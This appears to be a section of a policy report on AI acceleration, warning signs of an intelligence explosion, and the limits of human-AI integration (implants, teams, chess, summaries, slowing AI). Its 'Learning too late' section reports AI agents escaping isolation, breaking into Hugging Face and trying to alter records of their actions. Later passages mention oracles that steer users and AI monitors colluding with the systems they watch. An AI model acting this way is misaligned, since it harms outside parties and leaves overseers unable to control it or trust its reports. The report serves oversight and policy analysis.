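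If new uses of AI take years to spread, events will be easier to forecast, because people will have time to observe each one before it becomes widespread. Machines that think faster would do little to shorten this process, because the concrete for a new factory would not set any sooner. Researchers at GovAI partly agree. They say even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation all take time.

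Evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's abilities and adoption do not quickly produce results. Anthropic has strong reasons to adopt AI and knows how to use it. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code as in 2024, but METR estimated that its models were improving only about twice as fast. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues reported in March 2026 that many AI-written changes that pass a standard coding test are not good enough to merge into real projects. If results lag this far in software, they will probably lag further in hospitals and factories.

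Data on jobs are harder to interpret. Junior hiring at large technology companies fell while AI coding tools were spreading. Some of the institute's panel blamed AI, while others pointed to the wider economy. AI could have caused some of the fall even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because a technology that takes decades to spread can still change one kind of job early.

The main reply is that AI can transform some important activities without much physical change. The Government Office for Science judged in June 2026 that AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity. In one case that Genewein and colleagues list, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted fixes. Each flaw could have let an ordinary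 user take control of a computer.

Even in cybersecurity, defenders may depend more on people than attackers do. AI can find a flaw and write a fix within hours, but companies still have to test the fix and install it on their machines, and an attacker needs only one machine without it. The difference could be greater in biology, because a virus spreads without help, whereas health services have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time.

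Both sides could therefore be right, because slow adoption could keep economic growth steady and fairly predictable while AI changed software and computer security within months. Slow adoption could also mean that economic data gave little warning of fast progress. AI research is mostly digital, so the systems inside a few companies could improve a great deal while employment and output figures looked normal.

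### Learning too late

AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research ability for internal use. The public would then learn about a major advance only after it had begun to speed up further research.

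Even the company that runs AI systems can be late to learn what they have done. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be doing cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

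Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which outside evaluators would consider a model's actions problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

*The window for action may close* argues that normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, and that it may be too late to act once one begins. Governments would therefore have to prepare laws, emergency plans and technical safeguards beforehand, and put them into effect as evidence appeared. The paper's 22 GovAI authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026).

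The authors do not claim that an explosion is certain, and they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They have no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow progress, or data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They also accept that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

Much of the missing information exists only inside AI companies. Existing reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must report. The paper suggests that governments consider requiring companies to give officials and outside auditors the kind of standard data that Cunningham and colleagues asked for, on research spending, algorithms and AI's share of the work. Companies would also report how much shortages of computation or data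 hold them back, how they supervise AI in important research decisions, and any incidents involving their internal systems.

The paper also suggests that independent experts could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies as auditors. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. Auditors inside a company could get information much sooner than officials who wait for reports. If a year's worth of progress took five weeks, each quarterly report would cover more than two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

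Better information might not end the disagreement about what will happen. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that experts who disagree also make different assumptions about how AI research works. The same data could therefore fit both an approaching explosion and an approaching plateau. People disagreed so much about what METR's measurements implied that METR set up a survey, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the consequences of several hypothetical advances in automated research.

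Governments can prepare without settling that disagreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It found that how much this would speed up AI is less well understood, but still supported some preparation. GovAI suggests preparing options such as limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and shutting down dangerous research experiments. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

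Someone would also have to decide when to use these powers, and the 22 authors acknowledge that nobody can define precisely when an intelligence explosion starts. An early alarm would often be false. In the example of the 20 doublings, an alarm after two years would rest on a difference too small to measure reliably. The evidence would be much clearer by the fourth year, but in the fastest case governments would then have less than a year to act.

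## Could people keep up by joining themselves to AI?

Closer links with AI would help people do more, but they would probably not let anyone follow a system that works thousands or millions of times faster than a person. The human part of the joint work would stay slow, and a faster connection to the brain would not by itself make people understand faster. People might not need such a link if they had reliable summaries of what AI was doing, or if developers slowed AI down.

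### From better tools to brain implants

Human-AI integration is any arrangement that makes AI part of a person's own thinking, from constant use of an assistant to an implant in the brain. The hope behind it predates capable AI, and in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed computers that would help people understand and solve complicated problems. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much this slowed writing.

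In his 1993 essay, Vinge described "intelligence amplification", in which people work so closely with computers that they could reasonably be called superhuman. He thought this might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, because it starts with a mind that already works. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect it to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, so that people merge with AI instead of competing with it.

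Elon Musk argues for brain implants because he believes speaking and writing are too slow to convey people's thoughts, which he calls a "bandwidth problem" (MindBlog, *The unbearable slowness of being*, 2025). *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded, wants a faster link to achieve symbiosis with AI.

These proposals involve quite different arrangements.

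| Arrangement | What AI or the computer does | What stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Carries out tasks that a person sets | Choosing tasks and judging results |
| Human-AI team | Shares a task or decision with a person | The person's share |
| Brain-computer interface | Reads signals from the brain or stimulates it | Forming and grasping ideas |
| Whole brain emulation | Runs a working copy of the person's brain | Nothing, in principle |

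### The limit set by the human part

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster coding can speed up research, also applies to a person working with AI. If a share h of a task's original time must stay human and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole task goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people must still do the part of a task that takes up 1 per cent of the time. If AI does the rest a thousand times faster, the whole task gets done 91 times faster. If AI does the rest a million times faster, the overall speedup is still just under 100 times, and it can't exceed 100 however fast the AI is unless the human part shrinks.

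| Human share of the original time | Highest possible speed-up | Human time left in a 2,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 200 hours |
| 1% | 100 times | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 2 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1 million times | 7 seconds |

A 2,000-hour project takes one person about a year. If that person joined with an AI to finish it a million times faster, they could spend only about seven seconds on it, which is enough time to approve the result but not to understand it.

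A better link could speed up the human part of the work. If people did 1 per cent of the work and an implant made them ten times faster at it, the maximum overall speedup would rise from 100 times to 1,000 times. That is a gain of one order of magnitude, while the claimed gap between people and AI is up to six orders of magnitude.

The prospects are less discouraging for people who only want to set the direction. The head of a large company makes a few decisions a day that guide the work of 100,000 employees, and doesn't have to make them faster when the company grows. Similarly, a person could keep choosing goals while AI did a million times more work towards each one. People could stay in charge in this sense long after they had stopped following events, but each choice would cover far more work that they had never seen.

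### Do teams beat the better partner?

Keeping a person involved makes sense if the person improves the result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. To combine results measured on different scales, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

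| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever partner was better | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was the better partner. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

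In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, while those who are worse override it at the wrong moments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave too little weight to AI when it was right. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference on average in the 2024 analysis.

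These experiments cover a narrow kind of teamwork. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. Teams did slightly better than the better partner alone at creating things such as text and images, although that gain could be due to chance. The overall loss may also have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear gain or loss.

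That improvement has not continued in newer studies. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters had not tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but the researchers warned that other features of those experiments might explain this.

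AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of its data may be wrong. The comparison with the better partner is also demanding. Someone starting a new task may not know whether the person or the AI will do better, and choosing the higher score afterwards favours whichever partner was lucky.

There is still little evidence that adding a person to a stronger AI system will improve it. If AI becomes better than people at nearly everything, most human-AI teams will pair a person with a stronger AI, the type of team that lost 0.54 standard deviations in performance, unless people learn to contribute in other ways.

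### The rise and fall of chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with stronger machines. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, and both could consult a computer. They tied 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Computer help seemed to cancel much of his advantage, perhaps because it stopped both players from making tactical mistakes.

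In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than skill at the game or a powerful machine. For several years, people cited the result as evidence that human-computer teams would stay ahead of computers alone.

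Chess programs then improved so much that a person could add little. The programs of 2005 sometimes misjudged long-term plans, and a good player could correct those mistakes. Today's programs are rated hundreds of points above the world champion, and a person who overrules one is usually wrong. Correspondence players are still allowed to use computers and take days over a move, but games between the leading players nearly always end in draws.

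Chess may understate what people can contribute elsewhere. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so once programs come close to it, nobody can improve on them much. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed goal, whereas people working in medicine or business may know things that the AI does not. But the history of chess shows that a team of a person and a machine can beat either one alone for a time, then lose that advantage as the machine improves.

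Genewein and colleagues' "human obsolescence" standard extends this idea to all cognitive work. A system meets it when adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. The best chess programs are at or close to this point in chess. An AI system could meet Genewein and colleagues' preferred definition of superintelligence even if people still improved its work by supplying something it lacked.

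The team experiments measured something different from the human obsolescence standard, which is about whether people *could* add anything. Adding people never has to make the result worse, because a sensible group can always step aside and let the AI work. The losses in the experiments show that people often failed to step aside. In the bird experiment, people plainly could add something.

### How fast can a brain exchange information?

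Brain implants would help people keep up with AI only if the bottleneck were getting information in and out of the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that it is not. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

A fast typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute produces 13. Other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising random digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects at a glance.

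Slow fingers do not seem to be the reason people process information so slowly. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 a second, while hardly moving. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the nerve from each eye at up to 100 million bits a second. People already have a very fast link into the brain, and they use less than a millionth of its capacity when they read.

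According to *Thinking Slowly*, an article from Caltech, where the two work, the study suggests that a brain would communicate through an implant at the same 10 bits a second. That goes a little beyond the evidence. Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their bodies normally, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain. The rate also counts only choices that affect the task. A short sentence may carry few bits but still bring to mind a lot of knowledge that the speaker and listener share.

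Existing implants are slower than ordinary speech. Researchers design them to restore communication to people who have lost it through illness or injury, as Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Neurons to Conversation*. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists results for implants that turn attempted speech into text, including one that a person has used at home for more than 3,800 hours. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes another that produces a synthetic voice as the user silently tries to speak.

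| System | Words a minute | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Home implant, 2026 | 56 | 99.2% of words correct when copying set sentences |
| Text implant, 2023 | 62 | About 76% of words correct, from a vocabulary of 125,000 |
| Voice implant | 47.5 | Vocabulary of 1,024 words |
| Voice implant | 90.9 | Choice of 50 set phrases |
| Ordinary speech | about 150 | |

By Zheng and Meister's method, the home implant transmits just under 5 bits a second. The fastest figure in the table is less impressive than it looks, because choosing one of 50 phrases conveys fewer than six bits, however many words the phrase contains. These devices greatly help people who can't speak. Some may eventually match speech, but Khajehnejad and colleagues note that the devices can perform worse over time, may need a lot of recalibration and transfer poorly from one person to another.

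### Why a faster link is not faster understanding

An implant with a million electrodes could record far more brain activity than present devices. Jiang argues that what a person can express would not grow in proportion, because most of the extra signals are not messages. A word may be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, has just read it or has decided not to say it. The device could guess which, but the user would have to confirm the guess, which takes time.

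Better guessing would also make it harder to separate the person's thoughts from the machine's. Speech implants already use language models to turn uncertain signals into likely sentences, and Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a trade-off between making the output fluent and keeping it faithful to the brain's activity. If a far more capable AI system completed people's thoughts for them, they might communicate much faster but be unable to tell which ideas were their own.

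Sending information into the brain has a similar difficulty. You could turn the pages of a 500-page physics textbook in about eight minutes and see every page, but learning the physics would still take months, because each idea depends on earlier ones and you have to practise using them. Jiang makes the same point about physical skills, since one pianist's brain activity would be little use to another person with different hands, muscles and habits. He thinks stimulating the brain might speed up learning, but leaves open whether a device could ever write purely factual knowledge into it.

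A supporter of implants could reply that the person need not understand every step. The AI part might do most of the thinking and deliver its conclusions as hunches, much as Vinge imagined a superhuman mind with extraordinarily good intuition. The person would make better decisions, but would have to take the hunches on trust. Someone who reads the AI's advice on a screen also has to trust it, so the implant would save only the time it takes to read.

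Whole brain emulation could avoid the problem of speed by making the human part of a task faster too. An emulated person on fast enough hardware could think a thousand times faster. But the technology is a long way off. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and about 140,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A map also leaves out much of how each neuron behaves and changes, and nobody has yet fully reproduced even the worm's behaviour from its wiring.

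Brain emulation would probably arrive too late to help people keep up with a large gain in AI before 2050, unless AI itself made emulation possible. An emulated person would start with human concepts and a human working memory, so they would match the AI's speed but not necessarily the quality of its thinking. People who stayed biological would be unable to keep up with emulated people as well as with AI.

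### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

People can learn at least some of what a more capable system has discovered. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's neural network for chess ideas that people might not have. They looked for patterns of activity that went with particular plans, then kept only those that contained something missing from a set of human games and that they could teach to another AI system.

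Four grandmasters took part, three of whom had ratings between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the world's best. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

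| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Some of AlphaZero's plans broke rules that chess players learn early, for instance by giving up the queen for less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage. One grandmaster called a plan "not natural" but could explain why it worked.

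The experiment was small and had no comparison group of players who practised on other puzzles. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier than the first. Players sometimes failed to learn the idea being taught. One rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because it left the opponent with extra material, even though the lesson was that space on the board can be worth more than material. Schut and colleagues also noticed players mentioning the right move in their notes and then choosing a more familiar one.

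Even so, the result supports Hanson's view that people can understand the ideas of a more capable mind, at least in part and with time. This experiment appeared six years after DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017, and AlphaZero stayed the same while researchers studied it. But during an intelligence explosion, an AI system might have many successors before anyone had learned its ideas. The researchers also left out ideas that they could not teach to another AI system, so the experiment doesn't show much about whether people could learn the hardest ones.

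### Relying on forecasts and summaries

People often act on forecasts they could not have made themselves. Few people who carry an umbrella because of a weather forecast could calculate the chance of rain, but they know such forecasts are usually good. If AI had a similar record, it could help people anticipate events in the same way, without their being closely integrated with it.

By late 2025 AI was approaching the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test made up of questions that nobody can answer yet. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported an average of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It expected AI to match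 the superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend continued, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

A good forecasting record on such questions would justify relying on AI for similar ones. It would be weaker evidence that AI can forecast events with no precedent, including the effects of AI systems much more capable than the forecaster. People also have to wait five years to find out whether an AI system's five-year forecasts are accurate, and during an intelligence explosion the answer might come too late to be useful.

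Genewein and colleagues discuss "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Even an oracle that aims solely to minimise its prediction errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable, for example by steering users towards questions with easy answers. People would therefore need assurance that an AI forecaster was trying to inform them, as well as evidence that it was usually right.

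Summaries raise the same problem. A person who can read only 0.001 per cent of what AI systems produce could still stay informed if summaries included everything important. Genewein and colleagues encourage readers to have an AI assistant summarise their paper, and they include instructions telling the assistant to mention their definitions and not to shorten certain lists. They can give such instructions because they know what matters in the paper. But people who want a summary of a million AI workers' activities may not know what to ask for, and they can't tell from the summary what it leaves out.

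Some claims are easy to check without following the work behind them. If software verifies a mathematical proof line by line, mathematicians need only make sure that the proven theorem is the one they meant. For other claims, people could ask several AI systems from different developers to look for errors and omissions in one another's summaries, then investigate any disagreements. This works less well if the systems share blind spots. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI systems used as monitors would also have to avoid colluding with the systems they watch or being persuaded by them.

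Honest summaries could thus provide much of what supporters of integration want, by letting people understand the main developments and choose between options, though not follow every step. People with implants would still need honest information, since they could be misled through an implant as easily as through a screen.

### Slowing the machine instead

Developers could also bring AI closer to human speed. A person can't think a thousand times faster, but Genewein and colleagues note that a computer can run slower or stop for as long as its operators like. A company could have its AI systems pause after each stage of a project until people understood the results. Governments could limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which Genewein and colleagues think might ease the pressure on societies to adapt.

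Both measures have drawbacks. Slower AI could mean later medical treatments and slower economic growth, and critics argue that such delays could themselves be destabilising. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that many people would accept the delays, because support for regulation stays strong even when survey questions mention slower benefits. Competition is the greater obstacle, because countries that reject technologies that would make them richer or stronger have tended to lose influence to countries that adopt them.

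Competition is also a problem for joining people to AI. A company that kept people involved in 1 per cent of its original work could work at most 100 times faster, while a rival without people might work a million times faster. Unless people improved the results enough to make up for the delay, the company would be under pressure to remove them. Keeping people closely involved might therefore require the same agreements between companies and governments as slowing AI down would.
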